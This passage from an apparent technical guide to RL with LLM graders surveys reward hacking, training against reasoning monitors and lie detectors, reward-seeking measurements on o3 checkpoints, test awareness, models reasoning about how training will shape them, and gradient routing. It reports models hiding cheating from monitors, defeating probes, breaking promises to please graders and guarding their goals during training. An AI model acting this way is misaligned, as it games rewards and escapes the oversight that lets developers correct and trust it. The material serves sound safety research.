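If the reference judge is too expensive to run often, a cheaper signal can help the developer choose which checkpoints to grade. The self-internalisation gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues compute from the policy's own probabilities, peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four of their main runs. The detection agent that Wang and colleagues built can estimate from training logs when a suspicious habit began. The developer then needs to grade only the checkpoints near the gap's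 peak or the habit's estimated start.

Early stopping can't improve the best checkpoint in a training run. If that checkpoint isn't good enough, the developer has to improve the rubric or the grader and train again.

### Signs and remedies

The remedies in this table are starting points, and several signs may appear in the same run.

| Sign in the run | Likely cause | First remedy to try | Check that it worked |
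|---|---|---|---|
| The reference score falls by less than two standard errors | Chance | Grade more prompts before changing anything | The fall disappears with more prompts |
| The training score rises while the reference score keeps falling | The policy is exploiting the training judge's mistakes | Return to the reference peak and use a stricter judge | The gap between the judges stops widening on new prompts |
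| Both judges' rubric scores rise, but readers prefer the earlier answers | The rubric omits something readers care about | Add criteria for the faults readers name | New readers prefer the later answers in a blind comparison |
| Answers to unrelated prompts share the same headings or phrases | A template satisfies generic criteria | Drop 30–50% of criteria at each step, in blocks if many overlap | The template becomes rarer and the reference score holds up late in the run |
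| Answers get longer at every checkpoint | The rubric rewards added content | Set a length limit and penalise padding | Readers prefer the new answers at similar length and don't find them more complicated |
| Answers praise themselves or address the grader | The judge believes claims made in the answer | Add a criterion that costs more than the trick can earn | The phrases disappear and reading finds no new trick in their place |
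| The judge still gives credit after someone deletes the required content | The criterion is vague or the judge is lenient | Name the required content and check separately that it is present | Credit disappears when someone repeats the deletion |
| Most answers to a prompt score close to full marks | The rubric can't separate good answers from excellent ones | Add criteria that distinguish the two best answers | Experts agree with the new ranking |
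| The reference score suddenly jumps | The policy may have found answers that fool both judges | Read the answers before training further | People and a judge from another company also rate them higher |

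## When the score measures honesty or alignment

Reading a sample of answers will expose padding, templates and self-praise, but it is a weaker check on honesty. Suppose the fever policy sometimes states a dose of medicine confidently when it is guessing. The parent can't tell from the answer that the dose is a guess, and neither can a doctor who confirms that the dose is right.

The developer might therefore build a detector that flags answers in which the policy seems to hide its doubts, and subtract a point for each flag. The policy could learn to admit when it is unsure, or it could learn to hide its doubts in ways the detector doesn't flag, and either change would raise the score by the same amount. Agreement among careful readers is nearly enough to establish that an essay is well written, but it doesn't establish that an answer is honest, because a lie can convince all of them.

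Some detectors analyze the model's final answer, some analyze the reasoning it writes before answering, and some analyze its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it produces each word.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are about to cheat, and one possible remedy is to penalize such remarks. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), training a model on programming tasks while a monitor checked its reasoning for signs of reward hacking. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

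The experiment's design probably made this outcome more likely. The monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its code edits or other actions, because Baker and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. Josh Levy argued that this made hiding the intention the easiest way to avoid the penalty. If the monitor had also seen the actions, the model might have found it easier to solve the problem honestly.

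Developers can also put this kind of pressure on reasoning by accident. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that Anthropic did so repeatedly, and blames inadequate processes.

Some rewards for reasoning seem to be safer than others. Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, split the total reward into two terms,

$$R = R_{\text{output}}(y) + R_{\text{reasoning}}(c),$$

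where y is the model's output and c is its reasoning. They ask whether reasoning that helps the model earn the first term costs it points on the second. If cheating raises the output reward and the reasoning reward penalises any mention of cheating, the two terms conflict, and the model earns most by cheating and not mentioning it. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that conflicting terms would make the reasoning less useful for oversight, that unrelated terms would have no effect, and that terms pulling the same way would help. In their experiments, conflicting terms did make the reasoning less informative, and the models also found it difficult to do well on both terms at once.

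A developer can use this classification before training starts. For the fever policy, a reward for reasoning that lists the possible illnesses probably pushes the policy in the same direction as a reward for good advice. An output reward for confident answers conflicts with a penalty for reasoning that mentions guessing.

Rewards for readable reasoning are harder to classify. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively suggests that they are unrelated to most output rewards, which would make them fairly safe. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Models trained with verifiable rewards sometimes drift into strange or seemingly meaningless language as they reason. Koller proves that a developer cannot limit this drift without also limiting the expected reward, and finds in experiments that the drift arises on new kinds of reasoning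 task, where training can't simply draw out an ability the model already has. So a reward for readable reasoning may interfere little with the output reward on familiar tasks but conflict with it on the hardest ones.

### When training on a detector produced honesty

The research organisation FAR AI has found conditions under which a penalty for detected lies makes a model honest. Its study *Avoiding AI Deception* used pairs of truthful and deceptive responses, and simulated human raters who preferred the lie unless it was detected. A lie detector that read the model's activations helped label the responses. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises the results.

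| Training conditions | How often the trained model lied |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies | More than 85% of the time |
| A detector that caught more than about 80% of lies | Less than 25% |
| A strong KL penalty that kept the model near its honest starting point | Less than 25% |
| DPO, which learns from saved pairs of responses | Less than 25% |

A simple calculation suggests why the detector's accuracy can matter so much. Let h be the reward for an honest answer, u the reward for an undetected lie, d the reward for a detected one, and t the share of lies that the detector catches. Lying pays on average when

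$$(1-t)\,u + t\,d > h, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad t < \frac{u-h}{u-d}.$$

If, for example, an undetected lie gets a reward of 1, an honest answer 0.3 and a detected lie 0, lying has a higher average reward than honesty unless the detector catches at least 70% of lies. A detector that catches 65% leaves the average reward for lying at 0.35, slightly above the reward for honesty. One that catches 80% lowers it to 0.2, so training should favour honesty.

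But t is an average over the lies that the model tells at the start. If the 20% that escape detection have something in common, a policy that tells only lies of that kind still gets the full reward of 1. An accurate detector therefore helps mostly by making honesty the better choice early on, before the policy has found the lies that escape detection. The other two conditions limit how far the policy can search for such lies, because DPO doesn't reward new kinds of lie that appear during training and a strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. That model was honest, which may be why the penalty worked here but did not prevent the decline in Liu and colleagues' experiments with LLM judges.

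FAR AI's second study, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, used programming tasks on which models learn to cheat without prompting. Training against a deception detector sometimes changed the model's activations so that the detector no longer fired, and sometimes produced a model that justified its cheating in its answer. When the KL penalty and the penalty for detected deception were both high enough, the models became honest. The right values probably depend on the task and the detector, so a developer would have to find them by experiment.

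Using several detectors may also help. In *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, Anthropic rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for hiding flaws in code from monitors. When Anthropic trained the model against a single monitor, whether that monitor read only the code or also the reasoning, the model's reasoning helped it succeed. When it trained the model against both monitors together, the model could no longer use reasoning to help it succeed without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. This is encouraging evidence for combining detectors, but it comes from one model from early 2025, and a more capable model might learn to evade both monitors.

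Developers can also reward good conduct directly. OpenAI rewarded a model in realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, and reported broad gains on alignment benchmarks. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL* with open models and their own training scenarios, using 100 steps of GRPO. GPT-OSS-20B improved in subjects left out of training and on separate alignment benchmarks, and it became harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for these models and that newer models had less room to improve.

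Gains on tests left out of training are better evidence of alignment than a rise in the training score, and Chen and colleagues found such gains in their study of automated alignment researchers. These gains don't prove better alignment, because a model that had learned what generally scores well on alignment tests would improve on new tests too.

### The dispute over training on detectors

The objection to training on detectors is older than most of these experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train on what a model outputs, and never on how it got there or on the tools for finding out. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, goes further and objects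 even to training against detectors of bad outputs. Wentworth argues that this solves some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, which makes the remaining problems harder to find.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubts that there is a principled difference between training on a model's outputs and training on its internals. All training optimizes some stand-in for what developers want, and some things may be easier to specify with access to internals, such as whether the model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched. Nanda therefore thinks that whether training on internals is safe is an open empirical question worth researching.

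Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, replied that it is important to keep a held-out detector. A developer who trains only on outputs can still check the model's reasoning and activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, there is no further check to show whether the model has simply learned to hide it there too. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method until somebody shows that it causes concealment, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

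Nanda answered that many different detectors could be built from a model's internals. If training defeats a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations), a more complex probe or a different technique may still work. If the probe stays fixed during training, a developer can probably train a new one afterwards and use it as the held-out check. Nanda worries more about methods that retrain the probe every hundred steps or so, because they could leave a model in which no probe works. But regular retraining would probably also make the method more effective at changing behaviour.

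The two agree that something has to stay out of training, but disagree about how likely it is that a usable detector will remain. A developer can test this on a small scale by taking a model known to lie, training it against one probe, and measuring how many of the remaining lies a fresh probe catches. If the fresh probe catches few, the first probe should not be part of the reward. However, the result may not carry over to a more capable model.

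*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* prefers more targeted responses than a penalty, even where it favours training on a detector. For careless work and reward hacking, it recommends having the judge describe the fault in general terms, then training the model on a principle that rules out the whole class of misbehaviour, including versions that are harder to spot. If a developer catches a model scheming, or secretly working against its developers, the essay advises against deploying the model.

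### Measuring reward-seeking

When a grader rewards honesty, a model whose goal is honesty behaves identically to one whose goal is a high score. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed too (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, July 2026).

The team generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, training manuals and company memos, that described an invented grader preference as fact, and trained the model further on them. They did this rather than state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the statement or might recognise a test. The documents never showed a model acting on the preference, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

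Early attempts taught the model about one party's preference at a time, which gave unclear results. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The final method therefore sets the grader against another authority. In one copy of the model, the documents say that the grader prefers a certain feature, such as double quotes, while users prefer the alternative. In a second copy, they say the reverse. If p₁ is the share of the first copy's responses that have the feature, and p₂ the share of the second copy's, the measure is the difference in log-odds,

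$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means the model favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in most comparisons, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. The clearest result comes from a task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then can't finish its work without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

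| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the scale of the formula, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty was enough to lower that rate to 9%. In some transcripts, the model recalled both preferences and explained that it was choosing the grader's. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

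The trend also appeared in purely stylistic choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader over users, leadership or EU law rose during training, while preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. That difference makes it less likely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

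Training a model to cheat seems to have a similar effect. On one coding choice, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to hack its rewards shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not replicate the effect. OpenAI's run was probably much larger, and a model may need more training of this kind before it learns to think about graders at all. The documents may also have failed to change Olmo's beliefs, since Højmark and colleagues found that even their own models often failed to recall the documents on some tasks. Together, the two results suggest that reinforcement learning can produce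 reward-seeking but does not always do so.

Nobody yet knows why o3 and Olmo differ. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could eventually explain the difference.

Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints without safety training, so their figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Safety training wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, though. If a developer penalises a reward-seeking model for misbehaving, the model may learn only that graders dislike that behaviour in that setting. Its score would improve, but it would still be behaving well for the sake of reward.

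### When a model knows that it is being tested

A test of honesty measures how a model behaves during the test, which may differ from how it behaves in real use if the model can tell the two apart.

Suppose a model hides its doubts in 20% of answers when it thinks the user is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the test questions, the measured rate is (1 − a) × 20%. The measured rate is therefore 10% if the model recognises half of the questions, and 5% if a later checkpoint recognises three quarters. The later checkpoint appears twice as honest, but it still hides its doubts in 20% of its answers to real users.

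More capable models tend to be more aware of being tested, so this error could grow as scores improve. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The same score on an alignment test is therefore weaker evidence of alignment for the newer model than for its predecessor, though these findings don't show that the newer model is less honest.

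Counting how often a model mentions being tested will underestimate how often it is aware of being tested. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape future models. It avoided some behaviour because training might reinforce it, and added warnings or disclosures with training in mind. It also asked for certain outputs to be excluded from training or given a negative reward, and used its own behaviour to guess what earlier training had rewarded. In other cases, it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

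Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found similar reasoning in another company's model, on tasks that mentioned neither training nor future models. Their best guess is that it grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. The goals GLM-5.3 tried to protect appeared to be ones its developers would share. But a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well throughout training so that training would not change those goals. Its training score would then be high because of the fault the developer was trying to detect.

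This is one reason to look at rollouts from the whole run, not only the final model. Højmark and Newman recommend searching them for reasoning about training updates, and urge developers who find any to publish it. The search works only while models still write out such reasoning, so penalizing it could destroy the evidence. For the fever policy, the developer could also compare test results with the policy's answers to ordinary parents, with the parents' permission. If the policy expresses doubt much more often in tests, the test score is misleading.

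### Confining what the model learns from detected cheating

Discarding or penalising attempts that the monitor flags still favours cheating that it misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that is useful early in training may therefore fail to detect cheating later. Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which parts of the network learn from each attempt.

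*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Before training, the developer freezes the original network and adds two small sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to throw away. The model uses both when it attempts a task. Both sets learn from the attempt unless the monitor flags it, in which case only the disposable set learns, at double strength. After training, the developer deletes the disposable set, along with whatever it has learned about cheating.

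GRAFT also has to change how GRPO compares attempts. Suppose a group contains one flagged cheat with a reward of 1, an honest success with a reward of 1, and two failures with rewards of 0. Ordinary GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean of 0.5 and gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The permanent parameters are not trained on the cheat, so the advantages of the other three attempts would sum to −1. GRAFT takes the mean over the unflagged attempts only, which gives the honest success +1.33 and each failure −0.67, so these advantages sum to zero.

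At the same time, the model trains on related tasks where cheating is impossible, with the disposable parameters switched off to prepare it to work without them.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on an arithmetic puzzle that Qwen3-8B could solve honestly or cheat on in several ways. The monitor was a simple rule that detected only one kind of cheating.

| Training method | Attempts with cheating after training |
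|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO | More than half |
| GRPO with a penalty for flagged cheating | About 26% |
| GRAFT's two sets of parameters, but with the flags ignored | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Almost none |

With the penalty, the model switched from the kind of cheating that the monitor recognised to another kind. The monitor then flagged nothing, so a developer relying on it would have thought the problem was solved. With GRAFT, the full model cheated on up to 38% of attempts during training, but stopped almost entirely once the team deleted the disposable set. On a version of the puzzle that allowed no cheating, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model, about the same improvement as with the best other method.

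GRAFT also prevents cheating that the monitor can't detect, which is harder to explain, since the permanent parameters are free to learn from it. In the puzzle, this is probably because the full model already earned the reward by detectable cheating, so it had nothing to gain from other kinds. In some of the team's other experiments, undetected cheating continued throughout training but still mostly disappeared when the disposable set was removed. The disposable set may absorb most of what there is to learn about cheating in general, but Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for this as weak.

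These other experiments used a very small model, SmolLM2-135M, and six simple tasks. In one task, the reward gave extra points for any of four filler words, such as "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor recognised only three. A penalty taught the model to use the fourth word all the time. GRAFT reduced both detectable and undetectable cheating, although on these tasks it also needed a penalty during part of the training.

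The team also tried a version without reinforcement learning, in which Qwen3-32B imitated records of coding agents. Half of the records contained cheating, and the team labelled only a fifth of those. When told to cheat, the trained model cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on records with all the cheating removed. Without such a prompt, the cheating rate was below about 5% for nearly every method, so the advantage was unclear. The team did only one training run per method.

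With GRAFT, some of what the model learns about the intended task ends up in the disposable set and is lost, and performance was often lower than with a penalty. If the full model comes to cheat on every attempt, it produces no honest successes to learn from. Deleting the disposable set also won't remove undetected cheating that has little in common with the detected kind.

The method also depends on labels. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tests a way to do without them, which starts one set of parameters with a bias towards cheating. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, while methods with labelled examples nearly eliminated it.

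Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. None of their reinforcement learning experiments used an LLM judge as the monitor or lasted more than one turn. A detector of hidden doubt in medical answers would make mistakes that are harder to predict than those of a rule that misses one word in four, and GRAFT hasn't been tested on such mistakes. GRAFT's main advantage here is that the model gets no reward for avoiding a flag, so the detector should remain more useful for judging the finished model than if it had supplied a penalty.
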